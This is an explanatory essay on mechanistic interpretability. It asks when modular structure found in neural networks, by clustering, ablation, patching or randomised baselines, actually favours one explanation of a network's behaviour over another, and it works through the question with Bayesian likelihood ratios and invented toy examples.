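# When Modular Structure Inside a Neural Network Favours One Explanation of Its Behaviour Over Another

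## What a finding of modules must do to favour one explanation

An artificial neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody specifies the method the trained network uses, so researchers have to study its internals to find it. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, and one of its most common findings is that a network divides into parts. For example, some neurons may serve one task and others another, or a small set of components may be enough to produce a behaviour without the rest of the network.

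Researchers often take a network's division into modules as support for one explanation of how the network works. How much support it gives depends on the rival explanations. If every serious rival also predicts the division, finding it does not favour one explanation over another.

### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron in such a network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result for a given input is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, each layer takes its input from earlier ones, and the last layer produces the network's answer.

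Most large language models are transformers. A transformer works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which runs through all the layers. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) adopts a picture in which two kinds of component read from this stream and write their results back to it. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, a head might bring to a verb the information that its subject was singular. Multi-layer perceptrons, which are blocks of ordinary neurons, work on the information at one token. At the end, the model uses the stream to compute a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Because all components share one stream, any component can affect any later one. Nothing in the architecture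 reserves one part for grammar and another for arithmetic, so any such parts must result from training.

### Partitions and modules

A partition is any division of a network's neurons, weights or activations into groups, whether or not the groups do separate jobs. A clustering algorithm will return the best partition it finds, even when no good one exists. A module is a group that does one job and can be changed or removed with little effect on the others.

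The same gap separates structural from functional modularity. A network has structural modularity when connections are dense within groups and sparse between them. The usual measure, Q, compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected if the connections were shuffled at random. Functional modularity means that different groups carry out different computations, and showing it requires interventions. The classic pattern is a double dissociation, where damage to one part impairs one function and damage to another part impairs a different function.

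It would be convenient if structure implied function, but Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a case where it mostly does not. They joined two densely connected subnetworks by a fraction p of the possible cross-connections, which gives

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

so that Q runs from 0, when every cross-connection is present, to 0.5, when none is. Each subnetwork saw its own handwritten digit. The task was to return one digit or the other, depending on whether both were odd or both even, and for this the two halves need to exchange a single bit. One could hardly ask for a better invitation to specialise. Yet a Q of 0.35 was compatible with little or no specialisation, and on two of the three measures of specialisation the rise began only above 0.49, with fewer than one possible cross-connection in a hundred in place. In later work with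 smaller subnetworks, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, again found only weak specialisation at values of Q above 0.4. These are toy networks, and the thresholds need not carry over to a language model. They do show that a partition with a high Q can turn up under an account on which the groups have separate jobs and also under an account on which they do not.

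A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that someone claims produces a given behaviour. It need not be a module, because its components may also belong to circuits for other behaviours.

### Interventions on a toy network

To find out what a part does, researchers interfere with it. Take an invented network that has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". Its score M is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Three neurons with activations a, b and c feed this score, and B does so through a later neuron that stays at zero until b passes one half:

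M = 3a + max(0, 2b − 1) + c − 3

On the plural sentence, all three activations are 1, so M = 2 and the network answers "are". On the matched singular sentence, "The key on the cabinet", A and B fall to 0, but C stays at 1 because it responds to any noun. M is then −2, and the network answers "is". Here, the plural sentence is what researchers call the clean input, and the singular sentence is the corrupted input.

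| Neuron | Activation, clean | Activation, corrupted | Change in M after zero ablation | Change in M after patching | Attribution estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and by that test B and C matter equally. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over a dataset. If the dataset has equal numbers of singular and plural sentences, the average of C is 1, and C no longer appears important. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces the activation with the value the same component had on another input. Patching C from the singular sentence changes nothing, which is the right result if the question is how the network tells singular from plural. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim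 and Nanda, 2024) explains that, in general, the method finds components that process the difference between the two inputs and misses whatever the inputs share.

The direction of patching also matters. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run shows which parts the behaviour needs, and putting clean activations into a corrupted run shows which parts are enough to restore it. In the toy network both give the same sizes of effect, because the contributions add. Heimersheim and Nanda work through two cases where the results differ. If an output requires A and B together, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough, corrupting only one has no effect, and a researcher who ran only that test on each would conclude that neither matters. Language models contain backup heads that behave much like this second case, though they usually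 compensate only partially.

Patching needs a fresh run of the network for every component, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, a modest language model from 2019. Attribution patching is the cheap substitute. It estimates the effects of all the patches from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated change in M = (gradient of M with respect to a) · (a′ − a)

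where a is the component's activation on the clean input, a′ its activation on the corrupted one, and the gradient is the rate at which M responds to a small change in a. For neuron A the estimate is exact. For B it is 2 × (0 − 1) = −2, twice the true effect, because the later neuron switches off halfway and the gradient at the clean input carries no trace of that.

Attribution patching makes the same kind of error in real networks. On a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, Syed and colleagues found that attribution scores correlated only weakly with true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as they should have been. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace the main error to the network downstream of the patched component. With δ = a′ − a and H the matrix of second derivatives of M, the leading part of the error is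 ½ δᵀHδ. A researcher cannot estimate this term from the component's own response curve, because the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature and had almost no correlation with it. Computing the missing term directly, in several small steps, cut the error by up to 82% on an eight-billion-parameter model.

Scores for single components are a means to finding a circuit, and the usual test of a circuit is its faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Hanna and colleagues compute it as

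(m − b′) / (b − b′)

where b is the whole model's score on clean inputs, b′ its score on corrupted inputs, and m the score when only the circuit receives clean activations. (Their circuits consist of connections; neurons serve for the toy case.) The circuit {A, B} scores (2 + 2) / (2 + 2), or 100%. A alone gives m = 1 and scores 75%.

Overlap, unlike faithfulness, is the number of components that two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Suppose an earlier study had named {A, B, C}. The set {B, C} overlaps with it by two thirds but has a faithfulness of 25%, while {A} overlaps by only one third but has a faithfulness of 75%. Hanna and colleagues found a similar mismatch in GPT-2 small, where attribution patching recovered circuits that shared many components with the known ones but were less faithful than the circuits from their improved method. *Correcting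 Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) also cautions that low error on the effects of single components does not imply that the circuit is faithful when one intervenes on all of it at once.

### Superposition

All this assumes that researchers intervene on the right units, and single neurons may be the wrong ones. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features of the input. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) warn in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, that interpretations of such neurons are more likely to be wrong or incomplete.

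The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A space of n neurons can hold only n perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Suppose two neurons carry three features, French text, computer code and dates, whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane. When only French is present, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5, which a later neuron can turn into zero. The scheme works as long as the features seldom occur together, because when French and code are both present, the reading for each is only 0.5.

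If the French direction lies along the axis of the first unit, that unit rises for French and falls for code and dates. Setting it to zero erases French and reduces the readings for code and dates by a quarter. An experimenter would see one unit with three functions. It is better to describe the network in terms of subspaces, which are sets of directions that need not line up with single neurons. But subspaces do not guarantee clean modules, because removing one direction does some damage to any others that are not perpendicular to it. A network might use French, code and dates in entirely separate computations and still look entangled under ablation.

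Analyses that use directions as the parts must also consider rival explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes an experiment in which patching what seemed to be the right direction for a feature produced the expected change in behaviour, but activating a perpendicular direction in the same subspace produced the same change. The paper also cites a comparison of sparse autoencoders, tools that learn a set of candidate feature directions from a model's activations. About a third of the features that a larger autoencoder found were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data, so the list of parts depends partly on which autoencoder is used.

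### The arithmetic of support

Bayes' rule gives the cleanest statement of what a finding has to do. In its odds form, for two accounts A and B:

odds after the finding = odds before × P(finding if A) / P(finding if B)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A finding favours A over B exactly to the extent that it is more probable under A than under B. Even if A predicted the finding correctly, we still need to know how probable it was under B.

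Suppose A and B are the only possible explanations of a network's behaviour, and they are equally likely at first. A researcher then finds that the network divides into groups with different activity on different tasks. The probability of this finding was 0.9 if A is true and 0.7 if B is true. The odds of A against B therefore rise from 1:1 to about 1.29:1 (0.9 / 0.7), and the probability of A rises from 50% to 56%. A paper could accurately describe the finding as what A predicts, even though it should hardly change a reader's mind.

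Now the researcher adds a control, an intervention chosen because the accounts disagree about its result. The observed result had probability 0.8 under A and 0.1 under B, a ratio of 8. If the two findings are independent given each account, their ratios multiply to give 1.29 × 8, or about 10.3, and the probability of A rises to 91%. If the control had come out the other way, its ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.9 and the probability of A would have dropped to about 22%. The control is valuable because it could have counted against A. The search for a partition could have too, since failing to find one would have had a ratio of 0.1 / 0.3 and lowered the probability of A from 50% to 25%, a larger change than finding one produced.

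The result depends on the independence condition. Suppose that networks of type B that show the partition pass the control with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1. The second ratio is then 2, and A ends at 72%. Repeated tests of the same property violate the condition badly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, sets four conditions for accepting a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. That is a good standard for judging whether the circuit matters. But if two explanations agree that it matters and disagree about what it computes, most of those results will be the same under both, and even a long list of them can leave the odds almost unchanged.

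For most pairs of explanations, nobody can give more than a rough judgement of how probable the finding is under each. But if the rival explanation is that the method would report such a finding in any network, that probability can be measured. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found regions responsive to social emotions in a dead fish. The paper collects reports that attribution maps, probes (small classifiers that read information out of activations), sparse autoencoders and even causal methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It also shows that a probe on a randomly initialised language model could classify the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences with nontrivial accuracy. Running the same analysis on such a baseline network shows how often the finding appears without the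 claimed mechanism. The baseline can also be narrower, such as a network with one block of layers reset or a checkpoint from partway through training. Passing this test is, in the paper's words, "a low bar", since the interesting rivals are usually other trained mechanisms.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the analogy of two iron filings, one magnetised, that look, weigh and feel the same and can only be told apart with a magnet. The paper calls a set of hypotheses that no available interaction can distinguish an equivalence class. Each interaction so far has had a likelihood ratio of 1 between hypotheses in the class, so more interactions of the same kind will not change their relative odds.

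### Weak and strong predictions

The prediction that a network will have some specialised parts is weak. Networks with quite different mechanisms would satisfy it, and some random networks would too if the method for identifying specialised parts were lenient enough. A strong prediction specifies the parts, the effect of removing each, and perhaps the order in which they act or appear. Even a very detailed prediction does not favour one explanation if the rival explanation implies the same parts and effects, but detail makes such overlap less likely.

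The advantage disappears when the details are supplied after the result is known. Again using invented numbers, suppose a network's neurons fall into ten groups, exactly three of which harm performance on a task when ablated. There are 120 possible trios. The proponent of account A names one in advance, gives it probability 0.9, and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 119. Account B gives no reason to favour any trio, so each has probability 1/120. If the named trio turns up, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 × 120, or 108 to 1, in favour of A.

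Suppose instead that the proponent waits to see which trio matters, and then explains why A implies that one. Account A now has 120 versions, one for each trio, so some version will fit any result. If nothing in the theory favoured one version beforehand, each deserves equal weight, and A as a whole gave every trio a probability of 1/120, as B did. The ratio is therefore 1 and the finding favours neither account, although it will look impressive because the version of A presented gives it a probability of 0.9. With real networks there is more room for adjustment, because the analyst can also choose the number of groups, the clustering method, the threshold for a harmful ablation and each group's label.

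Under Bayes' rule, a theory that truly leaves no choice about the trio earns the 108 even if somebody works out its consequences after the result is known. But readers can rarely judge how much choice there was, and authors cannot reliably say what they would have written about a result they did not get. A prediction dated before the result removes the doubt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recalls that psychology turned to preregistration after its replication crisis, partly for this reason. Interpretability has a milder version in Heimersheim and Nanda's distinction between exploratory patching, which sweeps over components to find a hypothesis, and confirmatory patching, which checks a hypothesised circuit by intervening on many components together. The confirmatory stage protects against adjustment only if researchers keep the hypothesis fixed when the result disappoints them.

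Lin and Liu examined ten papers, several of them among the best known in the field, and found that none included a falsifiability test, meaning one that could have shown the paper's claim to be wrong. Three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as evidence for a causal claim without stating the assumptions this requires. The ten papers were picked by hand and coded by one person, so the counts do not estimate how common these practices are in the field. A follow-up on thirty papers used only titles, abstracts and publication details, and its two coders often disagreed about what counted as a stated assumption.

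### Which parts, what algorithm, and why

Accounts of a network's behaviour can differ over which parts matter, what algorithm those parts run, and why training produced them. A finding of modules can settle one of these questions without providing evidence about the others.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) borrow a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr that helps with the first two. It separates a system's function, the algorithm and representation it uses, and the physical device that carries out the steps. Rival accounts of a cash register agree that its function is to add, but they may disagree about whether it adds in decimal or in binary, which is a matter of algorithm and representation. Finding a separate unit for each digit and a linkage for carrying inside the register would show that it is modular, but would fit decimal and binary addition equally well. Counting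 the states of each unit, ten or two, would distinguish them.

Ablation and patching give the most direct evidence about which parts of a network matter, but even on that question they support weaker claims than the usual wording implies. Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose rungs are association, intervention, and counterfactuals about a particular case. Their running example is a language model refusing a harmful request. If certain activations in a layer correlate with refusal, researchers can say that refusal is readable from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that intervening there has this effect on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, since a different circuit may produce the same behaviour equally well. In a pilot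 study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. That estimate depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable results.

Some researchers don't think the gap needs closing. The pragmatic view, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to Nanda and colleagues (2025), is that researchers should choose well-designed proxy tasks and judge their methods by success on them, whether or not they have recovered the true mechanism. For someone who wants to suppress a behaviour on familiar inputs, knowing which parts to switch off may be enough. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy carries over to the real target only if it has ruled out the internal explanations that would pass on the proxy but fail on the target. That seems logically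 right to me, but how demanding the requirement is in practice will depend on how far the target is from the proxy.

An ablation is even less able to show why training produced the parts. Biologists face the same difficulty. *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* lists several reasons why the nervous system of a small worm might be modular: short signal paths combined with local processing, shorter wiring, cell lineage during development, or separate functions for the modules. Each would lead us to expect modules, so finding them does not favour one reason over another. It is more useful to know whether the modules' borders follow position in the body, cell lineage or behaviour.

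Artificial networks can be retrained under different conditions, which allows a test that the worm does not. When Béna and Goodman retrained their pairs of subnetworks, specialisation rose as they cut the number of neurons or cross-connections. It fell when they made the two digits strongly correlated, so that a subnetwork could infer much about one digit from the other. Sparse wiring alone would not explain that fall.

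## Clusters of neurons in network weights

The most literal way to look for modules is to study only how strongly a network's neurons connect, ignoring what the network does. If some groups have strong connections inside and weak ones to the rest of the network, training may have divided the work among them. But the clusters could also be a by-product of something else, such as the spread of weight sizes, the methods that keep weights small during training, the starting weights, or the layout of the input. Whatever produced them, the groups might not do separate work.

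### From weights to clusters

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) turned image classifiers into graphs. The nodes are the neurons and, in the simplest networks, also the input pixels and the outputs. Each weight between neurons in adjacent layers becomes an edge whose strength is the weight's absolute value, so the graph does not show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another.

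To judge a partition of the graph into k groups, X₁ to Xₖ, they used the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = W(X₁) / vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ) / vol(Xₖ)

W(X) is the total strength of the edges that leave group X, and vol(X) is the total strength of the edges at each neuron in X, added together over all its neurons. A low n-cut means that most of the connection strength stays inside the groups. If we pick a group at random, then pick one of the edge ends inside it with probability proportional to its strength, the probability that this edge leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by k.

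In an invented network with two inputs and two outputs, each input has a weight of 0.9 to its own output, and the two cross-connections have weights of 0.1 and −0.1. If we group each input with its own output, the edges leaving each group have a total absolute weight of 0.2 and each group has a volume of 2, so the n-cut is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Grouping each input with the other output gives an n-cut of 1.8.

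A network with a thousand neurons has too many partitions to try, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which finds a good one approximately. Let A be the table of edge strengths and D the diagonal matrix whose entries are each neuron's total edge strength. The algorithm computes the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and those with small eigenvalues assign similar numbers to neurons with strong connections between them. In the invented network, the first eigenvector assigns every neuron the same number, and the second assigns +1 to one input and its output and −1 to the other pair. The k eigenvectors give each neuron k coordinates, and the k-means algorithm groups neurons whose coordinates are close. Filan and colleagues set k to 12.

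### Trained weights against shuffled weights

Their main experiments used networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). Late in training they pruned the networks, setting 90% of the weights to zero, because pressure to limit connections may be one cause of modularity in biology. They then clustered each network and 50 copies of it with the weights randomly shuffled within each layer, which preserves the weight sizes and the number of zeros in that layer. A network with a lower n-cut than all 50 copies has a p-value of 1/51, just under 0.02.

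These are the averages for pruned MNIST networks, with five training runs in each row:

| Method used in training | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Runs below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout (switching off random neurons) | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 (penalty on absolute weights) | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 (penalty on squared weights) | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

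Every network trained without a penalty on its weights was more clusterable than all its shuffles, on both datasets, before and after pruning. But the clusters are weak. Dividing by 12 shows that about 74% of a typical cluster's connection strength leads out of it, compared with 77% after shuffling and 85 to 87% in a network with random starting weights. Dropout lowers the 74% to 70%. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

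The L1 row shows that the n-cut can be very misleading. The shuffled copies there look far more clustered than the trained networks, perhaps because shuffling leaves a few neurons nearly cut off from the rest. Small detached groups lower the n-cut without dividing the bulk of the network. Filan and colleagues found this problem in some of their L2 networks, whose n-cuts were close to zero, and retrained them until it went away. That was reasonable, but it means the L2 results come from a selected set of networks.

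The finding also depends on the number of clusters and the type of network. Results were similar with 4, 7 or 10 clusters, but with 2 clusters none of 40 pruned networks beat its shuffles. Small convolutional networks, which slide the same filters across the whole image, did not beat their shuffles after pruning in any of 40 runs. A larger convolutional network, trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, beat its shuffles reliably only with both dropout and pruning. Six well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each beat at least 99 of 100 shuffles, though sometimes narrowly. ResNet-50, for example, had an n-cut of 4.125, against an average of 4.185 for its shuffles.

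When a network passes the shuffle test, the weight sizes in each layer don't by themselves explain its clusters. The clusters could still come from anything that affects where the large weights end up, including a division of labour, but also pruning, the starting weights and the layout of the input.

### Where the clusters come from

Filan and colleagues tested whether pruning explains the clustering by using a stricter shuffle that moved only the non-zero weights, keeping the pattern of surviving connections. The networks shuffled this way were more clustered than ordinary shuffles but less clustered than the trained networks. Pruning therefore explains part of the effect, and where the large and small weights sit among the surviving connections explains more of it.

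They also trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 such images, too many to memorise, the n-cut stayed at its starting level until pruning began, and after pruning none of 20 networks beat its shuffles. With 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and beat their shuffles. Their average n-cut was 8.75, slightly below the 8.88 for networks trained on real digits.

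The clusters therefore appear when the network manages to fit its data, and the training steps alone do not produce them. This counts against the idea that the clusters reflect sub-tasks, since random pixels contain no strokes or shapes for different groups of neurons to handle. Different groups might instead memorise different examples, but that could happen in any network that fits its data, so the clusters would be weak evidence of whether the task has parts. The result also counts against input layout as a full explanation, because neighbouring pixels in noise are unrelated.

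Two further experiments tested the division of labour more directly. In the first, each image held two digits side by side. For some networks the two digits always matched, and the answer was that digit. For others they were drawn independently, and the answer was the last digit of their sum, so it would help to read each half separately and combine the results. After pruning, the networks that had to add had an n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffled versions. The gap was much smaller for the other networks, at 8.92 against 9.04. In the second experiment, which used clothing in place of digits, the gap was again slightly wider for the adding task, but the adding networks had a higher n-cut than the others (8.64 against 8.45).

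The other experiment mixed MNIST with images of vertical lines that the network had to count. Filan and colleagues reasoned that if different regions handled different kinds of input, a network trained on the mixture should be more clustered than a network trained on either dataset alone, but it was not. Without dropout, the n-cut for the mixture was 7.96 or 8.26, depending on how the labels were arranged, compared with 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. Filan and colleagues caution that the line images are artificial, but the prediction based on a division of labour still failed.

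Initial weights can also produce clusters. Filan and colleagues randomly assigned each hidden neuron one of ten tags, strengthened the initial connections between neurons with the same tag, weakened the others, and then trained the network as usual. After pruning, the n-cut on MNIST was 5.75, far lower than in any row of the table, with no loss of accuracy. Training may have then given the tagged groups separate functions, but a strong partition can still start from a random assignment unrelated to the task.

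### Lesioning the clusters

None of this shows what the clusters do. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) investigated this by removing parts of clusters. They clustered the neurons in image classifiers, using either the weights or the correlations between neurons' activations, and split each cluster by layer. They then removed one part at a time and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing each of 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer. This baseline controls for the possibility that any group of that size in that layer would matter as much.

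Unusually important clusters were more common than chance would predict. Hod and colleagues used a statistic that averages 0.98 when clusters are no different from random sets of neurons, and rises when many clusters do more damage when removed than nearly all the random sets they are compared with. With clustering by weights across the whole network, it was 2.13 for an MNIST network and 2.54 for VGG-16, an ImageNet network. A separate measure compared the average damage from removing a cluster with the average damage from removing a random set. The ratio was roughly 1.5 for VGG-16 but only about 0.5 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, even though that network scored 1.50 on the first statistic. A few clusters in the CIFAR-10 network mattered a great deal, but many mattered less than a random set.

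If the clusters divided the work by class, with one group for cats and another for lorries, removing a cluster should hurt some classes much more than others. Hod and colleagues measured the gap between the most and least affected classes. In all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, the gap was smaller on average for clusters than for random sets of neurons.

Hod and colleagues favour the explanation that the clusters instead specialise in visual features that several classes share. For each cluster, they computed an image that excited its neurons as strongly as possible. In the CIFAR-10 network, clusters based on activations responded about twice as strongly to their image as random sets did to theirs. But those clusters consist of neurons whose activations rise and fall together, so it is to be expected that a single image can excite them all. Clusters based on weights avoid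 this circularity, and they responded at most about a fifth more strongly than random sets.

The networks that added two digits would allow a sharper test. If their clusters reflect a division of labour, ablation should produce a double dissociation, with one cluster needed for the left digit and another for the right. Otherwise, each ablation should harm both digits about equally. Because an error in either digit makes the sum wrong, the experimenter would need to train a separate readout for each digit on the network's activations.

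### How sparse the connections have to be

Such a readout can easily mislead, as Béna and Goodman found with their pairs of connected subnetworks. When they retrained a subnetwork's whole output layer to name a digit, the subnetwork was very accurate even if its internal weights were random and untrained. Its accuracy therefore did not show what training had done. They solved the problem by passing the output through a bottleneck of five neurons, which can carry the identity of a digit but little else about the image, and retraining only the step after the bottleneck.

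They added two other measures. For one, they searched for the 5% of weights that were best at naming a digit and counted how many lay in each subnetwork. Searches of this kind also find capable sets of weights in untrained networks, so they checked that the sets performed substantially better in trained ones. For the other, they kept one digit fixed, varied the other, and recorded how far a subnetwork's activity stayed the same. In each case the score for specialisation was

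(own − other) / (own + other)

where "own" is the subnetwork's result for its own digit and "other" its result for its neighbour's. A score of 1 means full specialisation in its own digit, and 0 means none.

On these measures, even a network with a Q of 0.35 could show little or no specialisation. The clusters in ordinary networks fall well short of that Q. If the twelve clusters in the pruned dropout networks had equal volumes, their n-cut of 8.35 would correspond to a Q of about 0.22, where the maximum is 0.92 instead of 0.5. The comparison is rough, because one measure counts connections and the other takes account of their weights. Even so, it suggests that we should not infer separate functions from clusters this weak without an intervention.

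### Training a network to have visible modules

Researchers can also make modules appear. Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives every neuron a position and charges the network for long connections as well as strong ones. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, adapted it to agents that learn from reward to move around small grids. Their penalty for a weight w between neurons at distance d is

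λ · log((d − s)|w| + 1)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and s adjusts how much length counts relative to size. At intervals during training, the algorithm also swaps the positions of neurons in the same layer if that reduces the total penalty.

With a strong distance penalty, networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons separated into visible modules for different directions of movement. In a three-dimensional grid with moving obstacles, one module used the horizontal coordinates to choose horizontal moves, and others did the same for the remaining axes. When the agent had to reach one of two keys, the modules still shared the input that identified the right key, which both needed. Performance fell moderately. Removing either the distance penalty or the swapping made the networks less modular.

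The method made the modules easier to see, but the Louvain algorithm, a standard way of grouping nodes to raise Q, still split some of them wrongly. Soligo and colleagues therefore added a step that merges groups to raise the sum of two scores: the share of a module's connection strength that stays inside it, and the agreement between clusters based on weights and clusters based on activations. The scores rose by about 17% and 34%, but this is weak evidence of better modules because the step selects merges that raise their sum. The researchers also changed a module's weights directly to confirm what it did, which is better evidence.

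Finding modules in these networks does not favour the view that ordinary training divides labour, since the penalty was added to produce them. But the penalty did not determine where the borders between modules would fall. Borders that follow the axes of movement are much more likely if the network solves a separate problem for each axis than if the penalty merely split it into convenient pieces.

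### The untrained network as a baseline

In large language models, researchers more often look for directions in activation space than for clusters in the weights. The obvious baseline for these directions is a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this baseline in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of them. In some versions they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and either randomised the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) as well or left them as trained. Another version was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token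 had a stable representation.

They then scored the features automatically by having a language model write an explanation of each feature from passages where it was active. Using only that explanation, the model had to classify whether marks on certain tokens in a passage were in the right places. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models the trained version scored higher, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference.

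The control suggests why random networks do so well. If a word always enters the network as the same vector, random weights will usually preserve that vector in recognisable form, and the autoencoder can find a feature for the word. A feature that fires on the word *Tuesday* is easy to explain and check. Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in randomised models, with features tied to one or a few tokens. They describe this measure as preliminary, but unlike the explanation scores, it distinguishes a network that has learned abstract features from one that has only preserved its input.

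High explanation scores are therefore not evidence that features were learned rather than preserved from the input, at least in the larger models. As Heap and colleagues note, the scores also do not rule out that autoencoders find something more in trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the wider question of whether these autoencoders beat random baselines at all.

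The choice of baseline can change the result. Versions with randomised weights of the same size as the trained model's resembled that model more closely than the untrained model did. A researcher who used only the untrained model as a baseline might have thought learning caused differences that came from the size of the weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with randomised networks into a statistical test and applies it to probes for BERT, a 2018 language model. If b of B randomised networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (b + 1) / (B + 1), so it can fall below 0.05 with only 20 randomised networks; the paper used 100. When the probes classified the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the randomised networks. When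 they classified parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised networks.

The layers that failed may still carry information about parts of speech, because much of it can be read from the tokens. The middle layers that passed contain something that random weights do not supply. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, a researcher would have to remove the information and see which abilities get worse.

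## Selective damage in brains, a microprocessor and recurrent networks

Neuropsychologists drew conclusions from selective damage long before anyone could ablate part of an artificial network. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca had patients who understood language but could no longer speak, and Carl Wernicke had patients who spoke in a jumble and could not understand what they heard. Post-mortem examinations later showed that the two groups had damage in different areas of the brain. The usual conclusion is that producing and understanding language depend on separate parts. Researchers who ablate parts of a language model and then test its language and its reasoning argue in much the same way. In an artificial system, the experimenter can also check the conclusion by using other methods to find out whether the separate parts exist.

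### Why one dissociation is not enough

In a single dissociation, damage impairs one function and spares another. For example, a patient might still read common words but fail on rare ones, either because the two kinds of word depend on separate systems or because a single weakened system fails first on harder words. A double dissociation adds a second patient with the opposite pattern. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955, and Tim Shallice later did much to work out which explanations a double dissociation excludes.

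Suppose both tasks depend on one resource, and a patient with more of it left never does worse on either task than a patient with less. If Ann does better than Ben on task 1, she must have more of the resource left, so she must do at least as well as Ben on task 2. If Ben does better on task 2, no single resource can explain both results, however much harder one task is than the other.

This compares two patients on the same task. Comparing each patient's own two scores is not enough. In an invented case, a mildly damaged patient scores 80% on task 1 and 70% on task 2, and a severely damaged patient scores 20% and 40%. The two patients do better on different tasks, but the mildly damaged patient scores higher on both, so one resource would explain all four scores.

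A true double dissociation therefore means that damage can affect at least two things separately. It doesn't follow that one is a module for task 1 and the other a module for task 2.

### Dissociations in systems without matching modules

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, challenged that last step by damaging a network that reads words. Most people with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, read concrete words such as "table" better than abstract ones such as "truth", but one well-known patient read abstract words better. Some researchers had taken this contrast as evidence of separate systems for concrete and abstract words.

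Plaut's network had no such systems. It was based on an earlier model by Plaut and Shallice, which represented a word's meaning as a pattern across many features and gave concrete words more features than abstract ones. One pathway led from spelling to meaning. A second sent a rough version of the meaning through a set of clean-up units and back, which pulled it towards the nearest stable pattern. Both kinds of word used both pathways.

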